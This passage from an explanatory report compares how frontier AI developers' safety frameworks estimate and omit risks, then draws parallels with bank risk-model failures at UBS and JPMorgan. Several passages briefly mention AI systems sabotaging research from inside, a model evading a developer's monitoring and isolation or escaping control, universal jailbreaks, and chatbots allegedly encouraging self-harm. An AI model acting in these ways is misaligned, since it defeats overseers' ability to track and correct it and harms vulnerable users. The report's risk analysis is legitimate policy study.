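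10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Because the probabilities multiply, AI could have a large effect even if it improved each step only slightly. If it made each of the nine steps a tenth more likely to succeed, the overall chance of success would rise from 6.4% to about 15%. Losses would more than double even if the gangs made no extra attempts.

Nobody has data that link a model's test scores to these factors, so the team asked experts for their judgement. It used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies had paid people to report. For each factor, each expert imagined a gang with full use of a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, then gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts discussed their answers and then revised them. Some of the same researchers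 had tried this on a smaller scale in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), and found that the models of the time helped attackers slightly.

Collecting estimates from experts is slow. The team approached 43 experts, but only nine took part, and they covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario. The team therefore also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different experts for every scenario. Where the team could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

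A computer picks a value for every factor from within one expert's range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many thousands of times. This produces a spread of possible losses, in which extreme values are rare. Multiplying together all the lowest values in the table, or all the highest, would put the chance of success between 0.1% and 43%. That range would be misleading, because the estimates are unlikely to be all too low or all too high.

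### What the estimates show

With the AI models of October 2025, the simulated experts' answers imply an annual loss of between $9 million and $1.7 billion from this kind of ransomware, with a most likely value of $103 million. For a hypothetical model that could solve the hardest tasks the team used, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion, and the most likely value is $196 million. Each range leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results.

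The $103 million figure is not directly comparable with the baseline of $102 million, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a long tail of large losses. Murray and colleagues therefore compare averages. By that measure, the models of late 2025 increased losses in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

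The largest increase was for fraudulent emails sent by amateurs. Estimated losses fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of that time might hinder skilled attackers. The fall is also partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and that alone can lower the average.

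These results are out of date. By August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, so the hypothetical model is probably a better guide to today's risk than the models of October 2025.

### The choices behind the figures

Estimating even a single factor takes a good deal of judgement. To estimate the number of gangs, the team started with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. It assumed that 200 of them were gangs of the right size, that 40% of these gangs attacked small firms, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in through software flaws. This leaves about nine gangs, which the team rounded to ten. The team's plausible range was 1 to 40, and varying this factor alone across that range would give a baseline anywhere from $10 million to $410 million.

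The number of attacks is no more certain. The team calculated that a gang had enough staff for about 150 attacks a year, that past successes implied about 350, and that a gang would need about 400 to earn a steady income. The team chose 200. Choosing 400 would have doubled the baseline.

The link to test scores involves further choices. The experts had to imagine a model that could solve every task up to some level of difficulty, but real models can solve harder tasks while failing easier ones. The best result available for BountyBench came from a model that had solved the tasks the team ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty. The team added these ranks to get 113, compared that with the sum of the numbers from 1 to 14, which is 105, and treated the model as one that could solve the 14 easiest tasks. This convention is reasonable, but a different one could have led to a different loss.

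Some tests are also poor measures of the factors they were used for. Cybench includes no ransom negotiations, but the team used it for the extortion step because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang could encrypt files. Neither test measures how well someone can deceive people into giving access, although deceptive emails are central to the scenario with the largest increase.

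The estimate also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI model, as if its safeguards didn't work, and that defenders don't improve their defences in response, so it may be too high. Risk models of this type normally include an allowance for routes to success that nobody has listed, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, so the estimate will be too low if a gang finds another way in.

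The estimate of total risk may also be too low when rare attacks do very large damage. Suppose 99 attacks cost $0.8 million each and one costs $100 million. The average is about $1.8 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will say $0.8 million. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates the total risk in such cases, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

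### Automated research as a proxy

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an example of a proxy. The danger is that AI could speed up technical progress so much that it threatens international security or suddenly changes the balance of power. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples of fields where this could happen, but for now it evaluates only AI research. It thinks this field probably suits current models best and is "more tractable to assess" than the others. It also thinks that faster AI research could by itself make the other dangers arrive much sooner.

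Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also do so if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic compares the new speed with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

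"Doubles" here means that developers make two normal years of progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year they use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, which is a 9-fold improvement overall. Two normal years would bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement, so progress has doubled in speed if developers achieve an 81-fold improvement, rather than an 18-fold one, in a single year.

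AI research is a sensible field to test first because it is the one a model is best suited to automate. A model that can't automate it probably can't fully automate robotics or weapons research either, since these also need laboratories, materials and physical tests. A negative result is therefore also evidence about fields that Anthropic doesn't evaluate. In the summary of its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic cited its model's strong performance on long software engineering tasks, but judged the model "far from being able to fully automate" research in the key fields.

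The inference is weaker when AI speeds up a field without fully automating it. Suppose a government laboratory combines a general AI model with its own simulation software and secret test data, and cuts the time to design a missile from six years to one. Anthropic would still need its researchers, and AI progress might not have sped up. The model would not have crossed the threshold, even though weapons development is one of the fields Anthropic names.

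The proxy could also trigger too early. AI research might speed up long before energy research, which has to wait for people to build and test power plants. Anthropic would then call for its strongest protections before the energy risk required them, which seems much less dangerous than calling for them too late.

Even a perfect measure of research speed would not measure the harm, because a change in the balance of power depends on who has the AI model, what they do with it, and whether their rivals have a similar one. Anthropic would have to judge each of these separately before concluding that faster research would lead to a catastrophe.

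AI research is therefore a tracked risk, while energy, robotics and most weapons development are closer to unmeasured risks. Chemical and biological weapons have their own thresholds. A reader who saw only the "very low" rating for automated research "in key domains" could easily assume that Anthropic had tested models in all four fields.

### Should companies put numbers on risk?

Errors are easier to discover in numerical estimates. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and recorded losses don't change, there is a clear reason to review the model. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is much harder to refute.

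The ransomware baseline allows a rough check of this kind. It implies that the ten gangs, or about 100 people, collect some $20 million a year in ransoms. The team believes that about 3,000 people carry out such attacks worldwide. If they all earned at the same rate, total payments would be about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the total for 2024 at $813 million, which is encouragingly close for such a rough estimate. But ransoms make up only about a fifth of the estimated loss, and the check doesn't cover recovery costs or the effect of AI.

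Numbers also make it easier to compare risks and to locate disagreements. US aviation guidance requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A regulator could set a limit for AI only if someone estimated the risk in comparable terms. Someone who thinks $102 million is too low can say whether they dispute the ten gangs or the 200 attacks. In one experiment, the team secretly altered three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons for them, before sending the set to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. The experiment had only one reviewer, but it is hard to see how anyone could run it on a rating of "low".

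The most familiar objection to numbers is that they give a false impression of precision. People will quote $102 million without the range around it, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. A company under commercial pressure could also adjust its assumptions until the risk looked acceptable. For example, assuming 150 attacks a year instead of 200 would cut the ransomware estimate by a quarter, and both figures are defensible. Publishing the range and the working helps outsiders notice such changes. Verbal ratings have the same problem, because a company under pressure can choose "low" over "moderate", and outsiders would find that harder to challenge.

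Sparse data is a more serious difficulty, and it is worst for the most severe risks. Ransomware gangs attack thousands of firms a year, but there is no reliable count of the attacks that fail. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so there is no record to learn from, and loss of control doesn't even have a baseline without AI. Murray and colleagues reply that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement where data are scarce. The comparison is limited because engineers design a reactor part by part, whereas AI developers, as Touzet and colleagues note, have no complete blueprint of how their models work.

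Conditional estimates avoid part of this difficulty. Murray and colleagues describe an estimate by the researcher Luca Righetti of how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would become if AI enabled a given share of science students to make a virus as complex as influenza. Such an estimate doesn't require a history of AI-assisted epidemics, but it still depends on experts' judgement about how many people would try.

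For omitted risks, the most important objection to numbers is that they draw attention to whatever people can count. SaferAI's estimates are in dollars, so they leave out deaths and psychological harm, although an attack on a power grid could kill people. The team also favoured attacks that were already common, and it accepts that wholly new kinds would need a different approach. It does not claim that its method works for bias or labour market disruption. If a company published a figure for ransomware and nothing for manipulation, an executive might well treat the missing figure as zero. OpenAI's rule that a tracked capability must be measurable already favours countable risks.

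Quantifying risks can reveal some gaps as well as hide them. The team went through the factors one at a time and found that it had no suitable test for deceiving people. A company that looked only at its existing scores might have missed this. A company could also make gaps harder to overlook by writing "not estimated" beside every risk without a figure. But checking each factor reveals gaps only within the scenarios already chosen, and the nine scenarios don't add up to the total risk from cyberattacks.

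## What current frameworks leave out

Every major framework leaves out some severe risks. Companies have good reasons for some of these omissions, and other policies cover a few of them well. Coverage is thinnest for harms that need neither an attacker nor a disobedient model, such as a president using lawfully bought AI to stay in office, or officials gradually handing decisions over to AI and later being unable to take them back. Hardly any company has promised to search for risks beyond its own list.

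### The main omissions

The table compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also has a few entries for Meta and for Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses. Those entries come from the 2025 versions that Stelling and colleagues examined, and Meta has since updated its framework.

"Probably" in the table means that the company gives no reason for the omission, so the classification is a guess. A changelog may supply the reason, but it may also be incomplete. The blogger thezvi gave this warning about OpenAI's changelog in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Comparing the old and new versions of a framework is safer than relying on its changelog.

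| Omission | Whose framework | Kind of omission | Other coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic | Excluded | Monitoring of attackers, usage rules, legal compliance documents |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere | Unmeasured at OpenAI and Cohere, probably excluded at Anthropic | Research and government contacts at OpenAI, legal compliance documents at Anthropic |
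| Large-scale manipulation | Anthropic, OpenAI | Excluded from OpenAI's main framework and unmeasured in its legal one; unmeasured at Anthropic in 2025 | Usage rules, investigations of misuse |
| AI that acts or copies itself without human control | Cohere | Unmeasured | Unclear |
| Concentration of power | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and Anthropic in part | Probably excluded | Usage rules |
| Effects on users' mental health | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Probably excluded | Rules for model behaviour, research |
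| Gradual loss of human influence | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Unmeasured or unrecognised | Research on AI's effects on society |
| Theft by sophisticated insiders and some state-backed groups | Anthropic | Excluded | Stronger security at higher thresholds |
| Combinations of risks | Anthropic, OpenAI | Partly recognised, but unmeasured | Some additional safeguards |
| Joint risk from several companies | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Unmeasured | Industry analysis at Anthropic, in some circumstances |

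Cyberattacks are the most surprising omission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits for them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. The Institute describes Mythos as one of the systems that companies judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions, so Anthropic acted despite the omission. But its policy named no level of cyber ability at which it had to act, so outsiders had no commitment to hold it to. The US government made its own judgement about a successor, Fable 5, and ordered the model's suspension within days of its public release in June 2026.

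Anthropic's 2025 policies had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a group, but version 3.4 covers only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's changelog describes version 3.0 as a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers elsewhere for the reasoning. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework still names all four kinds of weapon, but its higher tiers focus on biological and chemical threats, so it is unclear what nuclear capability would move a model up a tier.

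Cohere excluded nuclear and radiological risks and autonomous AI because it considers studies of their likelihood "limited in their methodological maturity". Neither the limits of these studies nor the secrecy around nuclear weapons is evidence that the risks are small.

Concentration of power means that a small group, such as a government or a company's leaders, uses AI to take or keep power without the usual checks. Seizing a country has always required thousands of people to cooperate, and AI could reduce that number. Anthropic comes closest to covering this risk. Its threshold for automated research includes sudden changes in the global balance of power, and at that level it recommends that developers guard against misuse by their own staff, including the chief executive. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations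 on its own. OpenAI's and Google's lists have no equivalent. OpenAI's definition of severe harm would exclude a bloodless seizure of power that did no economic damage.

That leaves usage rules as the main protection, and a company can enforce them only if it knows what its customers are doing. The Future of Life Institute reports that journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He did not know how the military had used the system, but said its use didn't violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

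A popular model's effects on mental health could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm even if the risk to each user were small. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. If a model had 500 million users and raised each user's yearly risk of suicide by 1 in 100,000, it would cause 5,000 deaths a year.

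The risk could still fail OpenAI's other conditions. A trial with a few thousand volunteers would not detect such a small effect, and OpenAI could probably fix the problem by changing the model. California's definition would also leave it out, because the deaths must occur in a single incident. The European code is the most likely to cover it, since companies following it are supposed to consider risks to public health.

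Gradual loss of human influence is harder to test for. A city might let an AI system draft its budget, then let it approve small items, and eventually no longer employ anyone who could write a budget without it. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control would not cover this, because the system could be following every instruction. A company might measure how often officials overrule the system, or whether the city could manage for a month without it. The company would have to take these measurements at the customer's offices over years, which may be one reason no framework here includes them.

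### Attackers that a framework leaves out

A framework can cover a subject and still leave out some of the people who might cause the harm. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard sets out protections against the theft and misuse of its models. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the standard so that it no longer covers sophisticated insiders or any insider compromised by a state. Before then, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. The standard also leaves out some state-backed groups. Anthropic still promises to maintain ASL-3 protections or better for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons.

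Anthropic's reasons for excluding insiders depended on the two threats the standard covered at the time. For weapons, the threat was that many people would get access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's refusals, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. For automated AI research, Anthropic worried mainly that AI systems would sabotage its work from inside, which doesn't require stealing a model.

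Those arguments are reasonable for weapons and sabotage, but a thief can use a stolen model for anything, including cyberattacks, which Anthropic's list leaves out. An employee who sold a model like Mythos to a criminal gang could do great damage without giving thousands of people access to it. A decision to exclude an attacker based on the listed risks can therefore be wrong once other risks are considered. Anthropic made this decision before it had a model with Mythos's level of cyber ability, so a reviewer should ask whether the reasoning still holds.

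Anthropic does recommend more security at higher thresholds. For novel weapons and automated research, it suggests roughly the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, a level that should resist even well-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all its critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

Anthropic's exclusions are easier to criticise partly because Anthropic wrote them down. Other companies' exclusions can be harder to find. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI only 10% for its description of how secure a model has to be, because OpenAI declined to say what would be sufficient. An outsider can't tell from that description which attackers OpenAI has decided not to defend against.

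### Risks that combine

Most thresholds apply to one ability at a time, but a model with two abilities may be more dangerous than either ability alone would make it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the example of a model that is good at hacking and can also work for long periods without direction. Such a model might get past OpenAI's monitoring and isolation, which OpenAI warns could compromise its ability to track and mitigate all other risks. OpenAI responds with safeguards against misaligned models, but it doesn't estimate how likely the combination is.

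This combination became a practical concern in 2026. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be a Critical cyber risk, it extended the monitoring and paused some training for two weeks. It also said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The framework already required safeguards during development for Critical models, so OpenAI had recognised the danger in principle but underestimated how much of its own research needed protection.

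A company that looks only at its own contribution will also miss risks that combine across companies. Suppose five companies each sell a model that could help a terrorist, and together the models create a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. If one company withdrew its model, the terrorist could use another, so the chance would stay at about 2%. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds almost nothing, and the five contributions add up to almost zero even though the total risk is 2%.

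Stelling and colleagues found that Google's September 2025 version of its framework let the company consider how much risk it added relative to competitors, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had similar clauses. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A company has a fair reason for wanting such a clause, because holding back alone may put it at a serious disadvantage without making anyone safer. But if every company relies on one, standards can fall across the industry without anyone deciding to lower them.

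Anthropic has since added some protection against this. It now promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is limited. If comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its competitors, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. These duties apply only if Anthropic concludes that the industry-wide risk is high and relies on the comparison, so they would not apply if it wrongly judged that risk to be low.

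### How twelve frameworks scored

The most detailed evidence on whether companies look for what they have missed comes from a study by Stelling and colleagues, first published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026. They scored companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than firm promises. One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

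The table gives some of the results, along with the grades for safety frameworks in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. The "best of all twelve" row is for an imaginary framework that gets, on each criterion, the highest score any company got.

| Company | Overall score | Risk identification | AI Safety Index grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | C+ |
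| Meta | 21% | 23% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | D |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | Not graded |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | |
| Best of all twelve | 54% | 47% | |

A company could therefore score three times the median by copying commitments its competitors have already made. But copying would not help much with unknown risks, because nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on commitments to identify them and the other three scored at most 10%. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, might turn up new risks. Nvidia mentioned tests for "emerging risks", but no company described a search designed to find new categories of risk.

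OpenAI once made such a promise, so it is hard to argue that it is impractical. In its 2023 trial framework, OpenAI included a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk and called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive". In the 2025 version, OpenAI still says that it reviews its categories periodically, but that version scored no better than 10% on this criterion.

A few companies did better on a related criterion, monitoring for new risks after a model's release. Meta and Cohere each scored 50% for their processes. Meta also explained how it might add "entirely new risk domains" to its assessments, but only once a model could carry out a threat scenario from start to finish. By then the model might already have caused harm at a lower level of ability.

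Companies were not much better at explaining the omissions they knew about. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for giving reasons. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk, but did not explain how the risks they left out failed to meet those criteria.

Because these scores cover only written promises, they could be too harsh or too generous. A company may do less than it promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Companies also get credit for having a threshold even if it is far too high. The team worked at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework, and that framework came third overall. The team assessed Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite. The low scores partly reflect a deliberately demanding standard, so they are more useful for comparing companies than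 as marks out of a hundred.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is more recent but less specific about omissions. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Risk identification is one of four indicators under safety frameworks, but the experts gave a single grade for all four. The index credits Google with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models to its framework, and Meta with giving more detail on how it identifies risks. The Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no framework, so they omit every risk except any that Chinese regulation requires them to address.

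### Should the list be short?

Anthropic defends a short list of risks by arguing that focus produces better safeguards, some of which also work against other threats. It says its policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" and should concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Its experience offers some support for this. It used to schedule comprehensive assessments after roughly every three months of improvements to a model, but found that this led its teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. Broad coverage also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as the work it monitors.

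Some evidence also suggests that safeguards generalise. Anthropic built its ASL-3 protections for known weapons, and it plans to cover novel weapons by applying protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses. Security that prevents the theft of a model also prevents anything the thief might have done with it.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues against relying on a short list of risks. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about human extinction from AI, but they speak for themselves rather than for the institute. The paper examines five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025. It argues that developers don't know the limits of what their models might do, so any list of dangers will be incomplete. A framework that allows development to continue when none of the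 listed dangers is found in effect treats all the others as negligible. Google's rule for accepting risk, described earlier, is a clear example. The paper calls on companies to estimate the total risk, including the part that nobody has anticipated, and to stop if the total exceeds the benefits.

Collman and colleagues' best example of an omitted risk is persuasion. In March 2025, Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in its policy because it was "not yet sufficiently understood". In the same policy, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no threat model outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. They point out that not understanding a risk is no evidence that it is small. Version 3.4 of the policy avoids the contradiction by dropping the promise, and calls only for Anthropic to state its criteria for choosing threat models. This is more honest about what Anthropic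 knows, but Anthropic no longer has a duty to defend leaving out the others.

Collman and colleagues also object that companies consider omitted risks one at a time rather than adding them up. Suppose a tracked threat has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a company leaves out 40 others with a 0.05% chance each. None of the 40 looks important on its own, but together they add about 2%, twice the tracked risk.

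Even then, a short list might be the better choice, depending on the total size of the omitted risks and how much safeguards against the tracked threat also reduce them. None of the frameworks discussed here estimates either. If concentrating on the tracked threat would cut its 1% risk by 80%, it would remove 0.8 percentage points. Spreading the same staff across all 41 threats might cut each by a third, which would remove 1 point of the 3% total and so be better. With only ten omitted threats, spreading would remove just 0.5 points, and concentrating would be better. Concentrating would also be better with all 40 if its safeguards happened to cut the omitted risks by more than a tenth, because a tenth of their 2% total makes up the 0.2-point difference.

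Safeguards seem to generalise to some of the omitted risks listed earlier much better than to others. Protections against theft and misuse should help with cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and manipulation, because in each case someone has to get a model to do something the company forbids. They would do little about mental health, gradual loss of human influence, or a government that abuses its power within the terms of its contract, because the model may be working as intended for a customer who has broken no rules. Anthropic's argument is therefore fairly strong for misuse but weak for these other harms.

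The opposing argument also has limits. Collman and colleagues compare AI safety with cybersecurity, where defending 99% of the weak points may stop only 1% of attacks, because attackers look for the undefended ones. The comparison works well for criminals, or for a misaligned model trying to escape control, but less well for harm to mental health, because nobody is looking for a way to cause it. They also believe that superintelligent AI, if anyone built it with today's understanding, would most likely end in disaster, but a reader can reject that and still accept what they write about omissions.

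The paper called it a "glaring omission" that Anthropic had standards for releasing and securing models but none for training them. Later events support that criticism, as OpenAI had to pause training and strengthen its safeguards in 2026 for much the same reason. Other criticisms in the paper are out of date, since Google has added manipulation to its list of risks and OpenAI has replaced the version of its framework that the paper examined.

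An estimate of unknown risks would be little more than a guess, as Collman and colleagues accept, and a company could easily guess low. They want companies to publish it anyway so that others can argue with it. They also describe a less demanding practice from the oil industry. Oil companies often treat a risk as "known" only when they have formally documented it and management has either approved a plan to reduce it or explicitly accepted it. Until then it counts as "unknown", even if some employees know about it. Anthropic's decision on insiders and OpenAI's on persuasion come close to meeting that standard, because each company published what it was leaving out and why. No company discussed here has published anything similar on concentration of power or gradual loss of human influence.

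## How bank risk models failed on what they left out

No disaster has yet shown how much harm an omission from an AI safety framework can do, but banks have lost billions of dollars through omissions in their risk models. UBS lost tens of billions in 2007 and 2008, much of it on mortgage securities that hardly appeared in its risk reports. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades that it kept expanding after a new model halved their reported risk. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it changed its modeling assumptions, which made it look less exposed to rising interest rates. Each bank reduced its reported risk while its real risk stayed the same or grew.

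### How managing to a number moves risk elsewhere

Take again the bank whose model includes share prices but omits an exchange rate, and suppose that the two are independent. Daily losses from share prices have a standard deviation of $3 million, and those from the exchange rate $4 million. The bank reports a 99% VaR of

2.33 × $3 million ≈ $7.0 million

but the true figure is

2.33 × √(3² + 4²) = 2.33 × $5 million = $11.65 million

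The reported figure is 40% too low. That is a serious error, though a manager who knew about it could allow for it.

Now suppose the bank hedges its shares by buying contracts that gain value when share prices fall, which reduces the standard deviation of the hedged shares to $0.5 million. Reported VaR falls by more than 80%, to about $1.2 million, but true VaR falls by less than 20%, to 2.33 × √(0.5² + 4²), or about $9.4 million. The bank therefore greatly overestimates how much the hedge has reduced its risk.

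The bank can then make the problem far worse by expanding the portfolio. If the traders have a VaR limit of $7 million, they are now using only a sixth of it, so they can make the whole portfolio, including the hedges, six times as large without exceeding the limit. The exchange-rate risk also grows sixfold, and the true VaR reaches about $56 million.

| Portfolio | Share-price risk (standard deviation) | Exchange-rate risk (standard deviation) | Reported VaR | True VaR |
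|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $3 million | $4 million | $7.0 million | $11.65 million |
| After hedging | $0.5 million | $4 million | $1.2 million | $9.4 million |
| Hedged, then made six times as large | $3 million | $24 million | $7.0 million | $56 million |

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Traders with a profit target and a VaR limit will look for trades that earn the most per dollar of reported VaR. A trade whose only risk is in the omitted factor uses none of the limit, so it is worth doing even if it earns very little, and the limit doesn't restrict how much of it they do.

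Unless the exchange rate was fixed at the time, a bank's losses would exceed its reported VaR on about 39 days in 100, so a bank that counted those days would soon notice that the reported VaR was too low.

Something similar could happen at an AI company. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous questions about biology, rate the remaining risk as low, and on that basis release the model to ten times as many people. The biological risk may well fall, while any harm to users' mental health, which the framework doesn't track, could grow about tenfold. The comparison is loose because AI companies don't give their teams risk budgets, but they do use low ratings on tracked risks to justify wider release.

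### UBS: a hedge against the first few per cent

UBS explained its losses to shareholders in April 2008, and the Swiss regulator confirmed the bank's account that September. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the largest source of loss was securities called super senior CDOs.

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a bundle of bonds divided into slices. Most of the bonds in these CDOs depended on American home loans, many of them to people with poor credit records. The lowest slice takes the first losses, then the next, and the super senior slice at the top loses money only when the slices below it have lost all their value. Rating agencies gave the top slices their best rating, AAA. Because these slices seemed almost free of risk, they paid very little interest, and outside investors didn't much want them.

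UBS kept the super-senior bonds it created. It also bought $20.8 billion of them from other firms, according to passages of the shareholder report reproduced by the finance writer Salmon in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. By the start of the crisis it held $50 billion. The business made sense to the traders because UBS lent them money cheaply, so they earned slightly more interest on the bonds than they paid on the loans. Because the margin was small, they needed a large holding to make much money. At a margin of a tenth of a percentage point, for example, a $1 billion holding would earn $1 million a year and a $50 billion holding would earn $50 million.

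For the largest group of these securities, the traders bought protection against only the first losses, usually 2% to 4% of the value. They had concluded from past price movements that this was enough. According to the shareholder report, the desk then "considered the position as fully hedged". On a $1 billion holding, 3% protection would cover the first $30 million of losses. If the holding lost 30% of its value, UBS would bear the remaining $270 million.

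The hedge also hid the holding from senior managers. UBS's reports to them showed positions after hedging, so a position that the traders regarded as fully hedged didn't appear. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that staff saw these positions as "VaR neutral" and that senior managers had no concise overview of the bank's total subprime holdings. This is an extreme case of the second row of the table above, with a reported risk of about zero.

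UBS had left out the possibility of a large, sudden fall in the value of AAA slices. A company with an AAA rating usually gets into trouble slowly, but a super senior CDO can get into trouble fast because a falling housing market can quickly wipe out the slices beneath it. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *UBS report lists failures in risk management* that UBS based its VaR and stress tests on five years of "relatively positive growth". They therefore contained no such fall. UBS had considered harsher assumptions for its models but rejected them as unrealistic.

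UBS had insured some of its other CDOs more fully, with specialist bond insurers. But it also left out a correlation between the insurers and the CDOs. The insurers were more likely to go bankrupt if the CDOs they had insured lost value, which is when UBS would most need them to pay.

There is little sign that anyone at UBS saw the danger. The Commission found no evidence that traders knowingly took reckless risks for bonuses, or that risk staff recognized the danger and ignored it. The traders added to their holdings in the second quarter of 2007, which suggests that they trusted the hedge. In May 2007, managers in the bond business wrote a paper that envisaged much higher VaR limits.

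But different people at UBS knew different parts of it. The internal auditors told a risk committee that an AAA rating on a CDO didn't mean the same as an AAA rating on other bonds. The committee asked for a study of whether the investment bank was exposed, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. Meanwhile, UBS's research analysts were publishing pessimistic research about the mortgages themselves, including a presentation to investors called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?". They didn't warn about AAA securities because they didn't expect them to suffer. Anyone who had combined the auditors' point with the analysts' would have had good reason to worry about the $50 billion, but the Commission's account contains no sign that anyone did so in time.

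The Commission thought that a ceiling on the face value of these holdings would have compensated for the weakness in VaR, but most of the business lines had no such ceiling. Face value is a much cruder measure of risk than VaR, and in most respects a poor one, since it treats a Swiss government bond and a bundle of doubtful mortgages alike. But no assumption about a hedge can reduce it to zero. UBS had also discussed a hard limit on the growth of its whole balance sheet since 2005. A risk committee rejected the idea for the time being in March 2007, and the bank introduced hard limits only in the middle of that year.

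UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, including $21.7 billion on super senior CDOs. According to the passages that Salmon reproduced, super seniors accounted for half of UBS's losses at the end of 2007, and the thinly hedged ones for about 63% of that half. Applying those shares to the year's $18.7 billion in subprime write-downs gives a rough estimate of $6 billion in losses on positions that the traders had considered fully hedged.

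### JPMorgan: a new model in the middle of a breach

JPMorgan's loss came from a model that the bank replaced when it was convenient to do so. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on the loss in March 2013, which included many internal emails and recordings.

The bank's Chief Investment Office managed deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. Its traders in London held credit derivatives, which gain or lose value as investors change their minds about how likely companies are to default. Their positions were so large that other firms called one of the traders the London Whale. In the first three months of 2012, the portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

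In January the office went over its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank raised its limit temporarily, and at the end of the month it approved a new VaR model for the office. The office's reported VaR fell almost at once from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their positions. The lower figure ended the breach and gave the traders room to buy more.

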